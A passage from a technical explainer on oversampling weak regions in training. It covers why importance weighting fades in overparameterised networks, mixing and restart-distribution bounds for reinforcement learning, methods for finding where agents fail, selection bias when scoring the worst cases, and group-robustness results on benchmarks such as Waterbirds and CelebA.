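A network with spare capacity can fit every training example, but then the weights placed on the examples may make little difference to the result. A model with zero loss on every training example has zero loss in every group, so it is optimal for both ordinary training and group DRO. It can still fail on new cases, and can fail often on those from a small group because it has seen few examples of that group.

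Byrd and Lipton tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect of most weightings was indistinguishable from that of equal weights. On average, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78 per cent agreement between networks that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine networks, which removes some of the random variation.)

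The reason is the usual classification loss, which is roughly e⁻ᵐ for an example that the network gets right with a large margin m. Multiplying this loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. The network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs, so the margins grow without limit and a shift of 5.5 eventually becomes negligible. For linear classifiers, the decision boundary converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

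Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training, including those of group DRO. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss. Their argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss. Every training step moves the parameters by a combination of the training inputs, so the total movement stays within the space those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all the examples, so the weights affect how the parameters reach that point but not their final values. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all ended with the same values for all 784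 parameters.

The theorems apply only to linear models and fully connected networks of almost unlimited width, trained for a long time with small steps. Each example's weight must also converge to a positive value. For classification with wide networks, the result also requires a mild penalty on large parameters. Such a penalty doesn't restore the effect of the weights unless it is strong enough to stop the network from fitting the data. With squared error, if the training loss still falls below a small number ε under the penalty, the network's outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε.

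Weights regain some influence when one of these conditions fails. Sagawa and colleagues obtained much better worst-group accuracy from group DRO by stopping early or, on the image tasks, using an unusually strong penalty. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) also describes benefits from reweighting in early training. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies models too small to fit everything, where the weights have their usual effect. Zhai and colleagues are less optimistic, citing benchmarks on which these methods rarely beat ordinary training in realistic applications, even with early stopping. Byrd and Lipton object that the actual strength of the weighting then depends on an unrelated setting, such as the size of the penalty. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats this point.

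These results apply to agents only in part. They apply most closely to an agent that trains for a long time on a fixed set of recorded driving and can fit all of it. Replaying the wet-junction records ten times as often may then have little effect on the final policy. Running new episodes at wet junctions, however, adds examples in new places, which the fixed-data theorems don't cover. Zhai and colleagues recommend more data as a way forward, and Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from a class changed the network's predictions when reweighting did not. Reinforcement learning also keeps changing both the data and the network's training targets, so the network may never reach the zero-loss state that the theorems assume.

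### What mixing protects

An engineer can limit the damage from oversampling by keeping some natural episodes in the training mix. Suppose a share 1 − b of episodes comes from the natural distribution and a share b from the known weak regions. The expected training loss is

L_train = (1 − b) L_natural + b L_weak.

If losses cannot be negative, the second term is at least zero, and so

L_natural ≤ L_train ÷ (1 − b).

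With b = 0.5, an agent that fails in 3 per cent of training episodes fails in at most 6 per cent of natural ones. With b = 0.9 the limit is 30 per cent, and with b = 1 there is no limit. These are true failure rates over each distribution, so the engineer must estimate them on fresh episodes. A network that has memorised its training examples could have zero training loss and still fail often.

The same equation limits how much an agent can deteriorate. If the retrained agent does at least as well as the old one on the training mix, its natural loss can rise by at most b/(1 − b) times the fall in its weak-region loss. For example, if the failure rate at wet junctions falls by 24 percentage points, from 30 to 6 per cent, the overall natural failure rate can rise by at most 2.7 points with b = 0.1, 8 points with b = 0.25 and 24 points with b = 0.5. Reshuffling is still possible even with b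 = 0.1, because it doesn't raise the natural failure rate.

Mixing gives much weaker protection to a stratum that the weak-region sampler never reaches. If the stratum's natural share is s, its share of training falls to (1 − b)s, and its loss is at most L_train ÷ ((1 − b)s). For a stratum that makes up 1 in 10,000 natural episodes, with a 3 per cent training failure rate and b = 0.5, this bound is 600. It provides no guarantee, because a failure rate can never exceed 1.

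Over 100,000 training episodes, such a stratum would appear about ten times under natural sampling, five times with b = 0.5 and once with b = 0.9. The chance that it never appears is 0.7 per cent with b = 0.5 and 37 per cent with b = 0.9. With b = 1 it never appears. Practice at wet junctions may also teach the car something useful for the unseen stratum, so fewer appearances don't necessarily mean more failures, but the mixing bound doesn't guarantee that benefit.

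### Restarting the agent in chosen states

Reinforcement learning has a more specific theory about where episodes should start. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) first consider the problem of states that an agent rarely visits. In one example, an agent moves along a row of states towards a goal, but two of its three actions take it backwards. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and it has no signal to learn from until it does. Kakade and Langford propose starting episodes from a restart distribution μ, which is spread more evenly over the states than the real starting distribution D.

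They warn that if the agent can represent only some policies, the best one for μ may perform poorly from D. This is the conflict in the one-parameter car. Their main result limits the loss in performance:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε ÷ (1 − γ)² × max over states s of d*(s)/μ(s).

Here J is the agent's expected return from D, scaled so that it doesn't grow with episode length. π is the trained policy and π* is an optimal one. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. d*(s) is the fraction of its time, discounted by γ, that the optimal policy spends in state s when it starts from D. The advantage of an action is the gain from taking it once and then returning to π. ε is an upper limit on the average advantage still available from the best actions, measured over the states the agent visits after starting from μ.

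The final factor is the distribution mismatch coefficient. For each state, take the share of time the optimal policy spends there and divide it by the share of training episodes that start there. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over all states. If the optimal policy spends 1 per cent of its time at a junction and only 0.1 per cent of training episodes start there, the ratio for that junction is 10.

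To prove the bound, Kakade and Langford first show that the gap between the two policies equals 1/(1 − γ) times the trained policy's average missed advantage at the states the optimal policy visits. Training controls this average only at the states the agent visits when it starts from μ. Switching to the optimal policy's states can multiply the average by at most the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state to how often the trained policy does. An agent that starts in state s with probability μ(s) spends at least (1 − γ)μ(s) of its discounted time there, so replacing the trained policy's visit frequencies with μ in this ratio adds the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

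The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The coefficient is finite only if μ covers every state the optimal policy visits, and for a uniform μ it can be as large as the number of states, as *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) explains. At the other extreme, *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) gives an example in which every episode starts in the same state. The optimal policy must go elsewhere, so the coefficient is infinite.

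Oversampling affects the coefficient the same way it affects the mixing bound. If μ combines natural starts with weak-region starts, the starting probability of a state outside the weak regions is multiplied by 1 − b, so its ratio rises by a factor of 1/(1 − b). States inside the weak regions get a lower ratio, but the overall coefficient improves only if those states already had the largest ratios. Kakade and Langford suggest mixing some of D into the restart distribution to allow improvement from the real starting states, but they do not prove the effect.

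Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that basic gradient methods unavoidably depend on coverage to some degree, even with exact gradients. Natural policy gradient, which rescales each step, avoids this dependence when every state and action has its own parameter. When parameters are shared, the coefficient reappears in their bounds, where it multiplies the error from the model's limited capacity. They also point out that keeping the coefficient small requires a starting distribution built with knowledge of the optimal policy. An engineer looking for unknown weaknesses doesn't have that knowledge.

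Choosing the start states gives no such protection when an agent runs indefinitely and is judged on its long-run average reward. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) explains that the long-run distribution of states does not depend on where the agent began, so no choice of μ can guarantee that the agent keeps visiting a given state.

### RICE's theorem and its assumptions

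*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to agents whose training has stalled. It runs the existing policy and uses a second network to identify the step in each trajectory that matters most to the final reward. Some training episodes restart from these critical states and the rest from the ordinary starting states, and the agent receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a critical state is not necessarily a weak one, since the agent may already act correctly there. But the method is similar enough to oversampling weak regions for its theorem to be relevant.

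The theorem replaces μ in Kakade and Langford's bound with the distribution of critical states. It says that the gap to the optimal policy is at most of order

ε ÷ (1 − γ)² × max over states s of d*(s)/d̂(s),

where d̂ is the distribution of critical states. The proof contains a further factor of 1/β, where β is the share of episodes that start from critical states. The final statement absorbs this factor as a constant. At β = 0.25 it makes the bound four times larger.

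The proof also discards the contribution of ordinary starts, so its bound is tightest when β = 1 and every episode starts from a critical state. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, mixtures did better than either extreme, so the theorem doesn't explain why mixing helped.

Cheng and colleagues argue that critical states are better restart points than randomly chosen ones. Their argument relies on the assumption that a policy with a higher return never has a larger mismatch coefficient. They check this assumption only in an environment with two states, and it can fail in slightly larger ones. Suppose the best route to a city crosses a mountain pass. One car always takes the motorway, while another wanders at random and sometimes crosses the pass. The motorway car earns a higher return, but its mismatch coefficient is infinite because it never visits the pass.

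A second assumption matters more for unseen strata. RICE requires the existing policy to visit every state that the optimal policy visits, and the optimal policy can visit a state at most C times as often as the existing one, for some constant C. This excludes any region that a good agent would need to use but the present agent never enters. Cheng and colleagues call this a "warm start" and say that their method does not work well from a "cold start", when the policy's coverage is extremely poor. In that case, RICE does little beyond applying its exploration bonus.

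Even with perfect coverage, the theorem would leave two gaps. First, it concerns the average return from ordinary starts, and a failure as rare as the crash with the mirrored lorry would barely change that average. Second, it covers only the states an optimal policy would visit in the given environment, but an adversary could force the agent into others.

Engineers cannot check the coverage assumption from the agent's own trajectories. After a few thousand trips, the Good-Turing estimate of the motorway car's chance of meeting a new kind of state could be close to zero, even though the car has never driven over the pass.

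## How weak regions are found, and how reliable the findings are

To find weak regions to oversample, engineers can group the states that the agent already visits or search for situations that make it fail. Either way, some of the regions they find may look weak only because the agent was unlucky in a handful of trials.

### Clustering visited states

K-means is a standard clustering algorithm. The engineer describes each state with a list of numbers and chooses a number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns every state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. A common way to choose k is the elbow method, in which the engineer tries several values and picks the one beyond which extra clusters no longer bring the states much closer to their centres.

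Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use both in ORCAID, but to balance the data rather than to rank clusters by failure. An agent visits some regions, such as those near its starting state, far more often than others, and rules fitted to the raw data would mostly describe the regions it visits most. ORCAID replaces each dense region with its centre, picks centres with equal probability, and adds a little random noise to create new states.

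ORCAID has a separate test for weaknesses, which takes a rule that describes the policy in one region, reflects it into the mirror-image region, and overrides the policy there. If the return rises, the policy had a weakness. The return rose 61 per cent of the time on a simulated swimmer and 14 per cent of the time on a simulated running cheetah, with best gains of 4.2 and 2.9 per cent, but never on a reaching arm. The test can find a weakness only where the policy handles the mirror image better. For example, if a policy steers a car equally badly through left and right bends, the reflected rule repeats the mistake and the test misses the weakness.

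An engineer could also compute a failure rate for each k-means cluster, which would come closer to the loop described at the start. However, k-means minimises total squared distance, and a small weak region beside a large safe one adds little to that total, so it may never get its own cluster. K-means also misses regions the agent has not visited, because it has no data from them.

### Clustering adversarial scenarios

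Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, clustered adversaries instead of states. In their simulator, a car tries to move into the left lane among three other vehicles. An adversary controls the throttle and brakes of all three. Its reward is higher when the tested car does badly and lower when the adversary breaks traffic rules. Chen and colleagues trained 100 adversaries against each of two lane-change controllers. Each adversary started from a different random network and did no deliberate exploration, so it settled quickly on whatever form of obstruction it found first.

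They then described each adversary by the distribution of states it produced, using nine numbers for the vehicles' positions and speeds and the car's angle. They compared distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. To group the adversaries, they used DP-means, which works like k-means but starts a new cluster whenever an item is further than a threshold λ from every existing centre. Chen and colleagues still guessed a number of clusters in order to set λ. They started from the average distribution, repeatedly added whichever distribution was furthest from those already chosen, and set λ to the last distance.

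Two controllers each completed more than 99 per cent of their lane changes in ordinary simulated traffic, but they failed in different ways against adversarial vehicles. The controller trained by reinforcement learning, which had completed 99.2 per cent in ordinary traffic, crashed 90.6 per cent of the time. The controller that followed hand-written rules avoided most crashes but completed only 7.1 per cent of its lane changes, because the other vehicles boxed it in. Testing only in ordinary traffic would have missed this difference.

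The size of a cluster is the number of training runs that converged on a similar obstruction. An obstruction found by 40 of the 100 adversaries might still cause almost none of the crashes in normal driving. The method can also miss weaknesses that take longer to learn, because each adversary stops training once it finds a sufficiently challenging scenario. The three vehicles only drive straight ahead, so no cluster can contain a vehicle that cuts in from the side. Chen and colleagues left retraining the car to future work.

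### Searching a fixed grid

Another option is to fix the groups in advance and search inside each one. Samvelyan does this in MADRID, which divides a simulated football pitch into 160 cells by ball position. A level is a starting arrangement of the ball and players. MADRID scores levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the agent's return. Nobody knows the best achievable return, so MADRID uses the return of a reference policy on the same level instead.

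MADRID stores one level for each cell and each of several reference policies. It repeatedly picks a stored level, alters it slightly, and runs the tested agent and the reference policy on the new version. If the new version has higher regret than the level stored for the same cell and policy, it replaces that level. A position near one goal therefore cannot replace a position near the other, and the search cannot converge on a single severe failure.

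Searching for high regret also avoids positions from which no team could score, because these have no regret. Google Research's *PAIRED* explains that, in a related method, maximising regret means finding easy environments that the agent still fails. Samvelyan ran MADRID on TiZero, a trained football-playing agent, and found failures including offsides and own goals.

Each cell keeps only its highest-regret level for a given reference policy, so the map can omit a second weakness in the same cell. A weakness that the reference policy shares produces no regret. The map shows the worst level found in each cell, which may be a poor guide to how often the agent fails there. To find out whether a cell is a weak region, the engineer would have to sample ordinary positions from it.

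### Predicting where the agent will fail

Predicting failures before running the agent is useful when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probability of failure from a given starting condition. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples. After 300,000 training episodes, their humanoid agent, which had to keep a simulated body standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They therefore trained the network on records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell much more often. The network's inputs were the starting condition, how far the agent's training had progressed, and how much random exploration the agent was using.

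The method draws many starting conditions from the natural distribution, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. For the median humanoid agent, it took 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In the driving simulator, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The median speed-ups across five agents were 3,100 times for the humanoid and 198 times for driving. The expected search time for the humanoid dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

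The same predictor can help estimate the overall failure rate. The method accepts each starting condition for a real trial with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, then corrects for the uneven sampling with importance weights. When failures are rare, this sampling rule is almost the same as Neyman allocation. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, 95 per cent of the time, took 15,000 trials instead of 510,000.

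This approach depends on earlier versions of the agent failing in ways related to the final version's failures. The predictor only has to rank starting conditions by risk, not estimate how often the final agent fails. Uesato and colleagues accept that the approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures are completely unlike the earlier ones. Targeted retraining could make that more likely, because it removes the weaknesses the earlier versions shared and leaves unfamiliar ones.

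If the predictor underestimates the risk of some starting conditions, the estimated failure rate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor covered the possible failures well, since badly undersampled failures would have made the estimates erratic. But an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate could still leave out up to two thirds of the total failure probability, so the predictor could have missed a type of failure. They suggest running random tests in parallel and using those results whenever they include at least several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

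### Searching for the worst case

Sampling starting conditions from the natural distribution may never produce the agent's worst case. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues instead searched directly for maze structures that made agents fail. Their agents navigated three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view and matched human performance on average. Such a search changes the maze, runs the agent on each new version, and keeps the changes that lower its success. They found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed to find the goal at all.

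These failures transferred to other agents, including some with significantly different architectures. This suggests a shared cause, such as the mazes the agents trained on, rather than an accident in one network. It also makes the mazes useful for testing new agents. But a worst-case search finds individual mazes, and each might be one of many similar failures or an isolated case. To learn how large the weak region is, the engineer has to vary the maze and test the variations. The search also finds only weaknesses to the features it can change, so moving walls will not reveal a weakness to poor lighting.

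An adversary that acts throughout an episode can reach states that no choice of starting condition would produce. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, noted that such adversaries often search poorly because they only add random noise to their own actions. Their method gives the adversary an extra reward for one of four kinds of exploration: spreading its visits evenly over states, moving away from regions it has already explored, luring the agent towards chosen states, or behaving differently from its own past policies. The extra reward can distract the adversary from making the agent fail, so the method adjusts the reward's strength during training.

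In one task, a walking robot trained with a robust method had learned to lower its body for stability. An earlier attack, which slightly distorts what the robot observes, failed to make it fall or slow down. The exploring adversary also used distortions, but made the robot lean forward and fall. Over four tasks, this adversary cut the performance of agents trained with the same method by 34 to 54 per cent. In a two-player game where one player tries to run past the other, it defeated the runner 83.91 per cent of the time.

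Zheng and colleagues also found that a defence that stops one type of exploring adversary can fail against another. An engineer who tests the agent against only the first type would think it was safe.

### How the description changes the clusters

Clusters depend on how the engineer describes a state and measures the distance between states. Suppose a car's state consists of its speed in kilometres per hour and a wetness score from 0 to 1. With ordinary distance, a difference of 2 km/h counts for more than the difference between a dry road and a flooded one, so k-means will group states almost entirely by speed. Scaling both features to run from 0 to 1, as ORCAID does with its continuous features, makes the change from dry to flooded count as much as the full range of speeds. The better choice depends on which differences affect whether the car crashes, which is usually what the engineer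 is trying to find out.

States that look alike can require different actions. Two screens from the video game Pong may differ only in the few pixels that make up the ball, but the player should move up in one and down in the other. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) measured how much such details matter. They trained a network to compress game screens and reconstruct them, then let an agent play from the reconstructions. With a standard method, which tends to blur small objects, the agent's average score in Pong fell from 14 to −8. Clusters built on that compressed description would have grouped states that require opposite actions.

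The score returned to 14 after they gave more weight to the parts of the screen that affected the agent's decisions and penalised reconstructions that changed its response. In another game, Q*bert, the improved version scored only 31, compared with 64 on the real screens. A description that depends on the agent's own responses can also miss weaknesses. If the agent ignores ice on a road, it will respond the same way to icy and dry roads, and the description may leave out the ice.

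A single weakness can produce states that look very different. A car that brakes too late may crash on both left and right bends. If the state description includes the steering angle, these crashes lie far apart, and clustering would split one large problem into two small ones.

The number of clusters also matters. A single cluster covering all four regions of the original example would show only the car's average failure rate and hide the wet junctions. Smaller clusters can separate those junctions from the rest, but each has fewer trials, so its measured failure rate is less reliable.

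### Picking the worst selects bad luck

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026), a benchmark of training methods for four-legged robots, uses a hypothetical case to show how misleading test scores can be. An engineer tests an agent four times on each of 2,000 levels and singles out the quarter with the lowest scores. However, the agent's true success rate is 0.5 on every level, so no level is weaker than any other.

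The chance of no successes in four attempts is 1/16, and the chance of exactly one is 4/16. About 125 levels will therefore score 0, and about 500 will score 0.25. The worst quarter is 500 levels, made up of the 125 with a score of 0 and 375 of those with a score of 0.25. Its average score is

(125 × 0 + 375 × 0.25) ÷ 500 = 0.1875,

or about 0.19. The engineer appears to have found 500 levels on which the agent fails 81 per cent of the time.

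If the engineer then retrains the agent on those levels and tests it on them again, its average score will be about 0.5 even if the retraining had no effect, because the low scores came from bad luck that is unlikely to recur. A study that compares the score used to select weak regions with a score after training can therefore report a large improvement even if the agent learned nothing.

The remedy is to select levels on one set of trials and score them on another. Gilewicz and colleagues run every level in two separate passes of four episodes each. They rank the levels by the first pass and score the worst quarter on the second, then swap the passes. This method, called cross-fitting, uses every episode for both selection and scoring, but never scores a level on the same episodes that selected it. In the example, it gives the correct worst-quarter score of about 0.5.

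Cross-fitting gives an unbiased score for the levels that the ranking selected, but the ranking may still select the wrong levels. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 0.2 on 500 of the levels and 0.6 on the other 1,500. With four trials per level, about 174 of the 500 lowest-ranked levels will have a true success rate of 0.6 and rank low only because the agent was unlucky in those trials. The table gives the expected scores.

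| True success rates | Trials per level in each pass | True worst-quarter average | Score on the same trials | Score on fresh trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 4 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 on a quarter, 0.6 on the rest | 4 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 on a quarter, 0.6 on the rest | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

With few trials, the agent's worst cases look too bad if they are scored on the same trials used to find them, and too good if they are scored on fresh trials. More trials reduce both errors. They also improve the retraining, since with four trials about a third of the extra practice would go to levels that were not weak.

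Pooling trials into clusters reduces the noise, but choosing the worst of many clusters brings some of it back. Suppose an engineer sorts 1,000 trials into 50 clusters of 20, and the agent's true failure rate is 10 per cent in all of them. There is an 89 per cent chance that at least one cluster will have five or more failures, a measured failure rate of at least 25 per cent, even though no weak region exists. Trying several descriptions and keeping the one with the most striking cluster makes such false findings more likely. The same risk applies to MADRID's archive if its regret estimates are noisy, because the archive keeps whichever level has the highest estimate.

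Noise can also make it look as if retraining has moved failures from some levels to others. If an engineer runs two identical agents 40 times each on a level where both succeed half the time, their measured success rates will differ by about 9 percentage points on average. A comparison over thousands of levels would then show apparent gains and losses everywhere. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate the average difference expected between identical policies and compare the observed difference with it. An engineer needs the same comparison to tell whether retraining has moved failures between levels.

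### Checks before training on a cluster

An engineer should first confirm a suspected weak region with new trials. The engineer keeps the rule that assigns states to the cluster unchanged, runs new episodes from the natural distribution or from naturally distributed starts within the cluster, and counts both successes and failures. If the agent's true failure rate in the cluster is 30 per cent, an estimate from 50 new trials there has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, which is usually precise enough to distinguish it from an overall rate of 9 per cent.

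Counting successes is just as important when a language model groups the failures. In one step of *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), a language model receives up to eight unsolved mazes, with three attempts at each, and is asked to identify the recurring errors that caused the failures. It is also told to give guidance that would apply to a new maze and to avoid claims about where the goal was in a particular one. This discourages the model from only describing the examples. But an error that appears in all eight unsolved mazes might be equally common in mazes that the agent solved.

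The engineer should also check whether the same failures still group together after reasonable changes to the number of clusters, the random starting centres or the scaling of the features. If they do, the grouping is less likely to be an accident of one setting. After retraining from scratch, the engineer needs to check the cluster again, because the new agent may not share the old one's weaknesses. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) gives some evidence that weaknesses can recur across training runs. It reports six runs of a maze-solving model, each tested on the same 1,000 mazes. The 36 failures fell on only 20 distinct mazes, and four of the six runs failed on the same maze. If the failures had been independent and equally likely on every maze, almost all 36 would have been on different mazes.

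Engineers also need to know whether the agent could have avoided the failures. They can check by running a planner or a stronger agent from the same starting conditions. If neither can succeed, more practice is unlikely to help. The comparison should use only the information available to the original agent. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) illustrates why with an experiment that mixed ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones. In the T-shaped mazes, the agent earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it, but could not see which way to turn. Guessing earns 0 on average and the best possible return is 1, so the agent's regret, the gap between the two, stays high however long it trains. A training method that selected mazes by their exact regret spent almost all its time on the T-shaped ones and did poorly on ordinary ones.

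Failures in a cluster may have several causes, and a good way to test a suspected cause is to change it. For the car, the engineer could dry the junction in the simulator, keep everything else the same, and run the episode again. If the car still crashes, extra practice on wet surfaces is probably the wrong fix. Rupprecht and colleagues used a simpler check on an agent that played Seaquest, a game in which a submarine must surface for air. When they searched for states in which the agent valued a particular action highly, they kept finding screens with little oxygen left, even for actions other than going up. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface, so they ran it on new episodes and found that it died mostly from suffocation rather than collisions.

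The situations should also be ones the agent might plausibly face. When Chen and colleagues reduced the penalty for breaking traffic rules to a tenth of its usual value, the vehicle behind learned to accelerate into the tested car. Practising against this could be worthwhile for a car that must withstand deliberate attacks, but it would use up training that an ordinary car needs for ordinary traffic.

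Finally, the engineer should set aside some of the junctions in the cluster before retraining, because only tests on junctions the agent has never practised on can measure whether it has got better at wet junctions in general.

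## Experiments in classification, where the groups can be checked

Image classifiers give a cleaner test of oversampling than agents do. A classifier gives each image a label, such as "waterbird" or "landbird", and researchers can also record which group each test image belongs to. They can then run the same images through the classifier before and after reweighting. Only the classifier changes, so the results show whether errors have moved between groups, and where.

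In most of these experiments, each group combines a correct label with a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the label in training but may not elsewhere.

### Known groups

Sagawa and colleagues made a widely used benchmark, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. About 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds on land, so a classifier can get most images right by looking only at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces are blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Words like "never" are common in the contradictions, so a classifier may treat them as a sign of contradiction.

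They compared ordinary training with sampling every group equally often and with group DRO, which keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Equal sampling, average | Equal sampling, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 95.1 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
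| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.8 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 64.8 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The loss is smaller than the gain but applies to far more images. In 10,000 images with the natural mix of groups in Waterbirds, about 117 would show a waterbird on land. If that is the worst group, a model trained in the ordinary way would misclassify about 42 of them, and 300 images overall. A model trained with group DRO would misclassify at most about 10 of them, but 650 images overall. This trade between groups is worthwhile if the backgrounds are likely to change, because group DRO's error rate is at most 8.6 per cent on any mixture of the four groups.

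Equal sampling did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI by both measures. Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasised the rare group to the detriment of the others.

Small groups are also easier to memorise. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C sets the strength of the correction. The best setting raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. When they set C too high, small groups improved at the expense of large ones, such as landbirds on land.

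The average can fall much further on medical images. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), a method that retrains only a network's last layer, using balanced groups, had an average accuracy of 78.9 per cent on a set of chest X-rays, compared with 88.6 per cent for ordinary training.

Some of the apparent benefit of group DRO came from weak baselines. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method, including ordinary training, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). On Waterbirds, ordinary training then reached 85.5 per cent in the worst group, close to group DRO's 87.1. The best result, 89.1 per cent, came from discarding images until all four groups were the size of the smallest, which left only about 224 training images. Across four datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged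 73.5 per cent for ordinary training, 78.8 for discarding examples and 80.5 for group DRO. Much of group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI, where it beat every other method by at least 8 points.

Discarding examples also held up better than reweighting in long training. With little regularisation (constraints that stop a network from fitting its training data exactly), discarding lost 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy, while reweighting the same groups lost 12. This fits the theory that reweighting loses its effect once a network fits all its training data. Idrissi and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy, so their experiments show that it improved but not how much accuracy the other groups lost.

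The most useful finding for engineers from Idrissi and colleagues is that knowing the groups mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. Researchers normally train many models and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for group DRO, about twice what group DRO gained over ordinary training. Many methods that claim to need no group labels still use them to choose a model, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does for all the methods it compares.

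The choice of examples for the extra training also matters. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selected small training sets from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3 per cent, and a better balance of groups raised it to 63.7. With the same balance, picking the hardest images in each group gave only 52.2 per cent, while picking easy ones gave 64.0. Filling a weak region's quota with its hardest cases could therefore remove the whole benefit of oversampling that region.

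### Discovered groups

The closest counterpart to clustering an agent's states is GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). GEORGE first trains an ordinary classifier and records its features, the numbers the classifier computes for each image just before its final output. It then clusters the images within each class by these features. Finally, it trains a new classifier with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

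It makes sense to use the classifier's own features because if two kinds of image had exactly the same features, the classifier would have the same accuracy on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means the features differ at least somewhat, and a larger difference makes the two kinds easier to separate. Even so, Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means and similar algorithms often missed small clusters, so they deliberately split the data into too many clusters, kept the small ones that stood out clearly, and filtered out the rest.

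*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compares GEORGE with newer methods that also train without group labels. ExMap clusters maps of which parts of an image influenced the classifier's answer. Garg and colleagues' method sends the images that a network gets wrong to a separate "hard" branch, then trains each branch to specialise. These are the accuracies in per cent, with group DRO on the true groups for comparison.

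| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3 | 63.3 | 95.7 | 40.3 |
| GEORGE | 95.7 | 76.2 | 94.6 | 53.7 |
| ExMap | 96.0 | 92.5 | 91.8 | 84.4 |
| Hard and easy branches | 92.8 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.1 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 92.7 | 90.7 | 92.8 | 89.3 |

All three discovery methods improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy. GEORGE achieved about half the benefit of knowing the true groups on Waterbirds and about a quarter on CelebA. The newer methods came much closer to the full benefit, but the branching method raised the error rate over all CelebA faces from 4.3 to 11.6 per cent.

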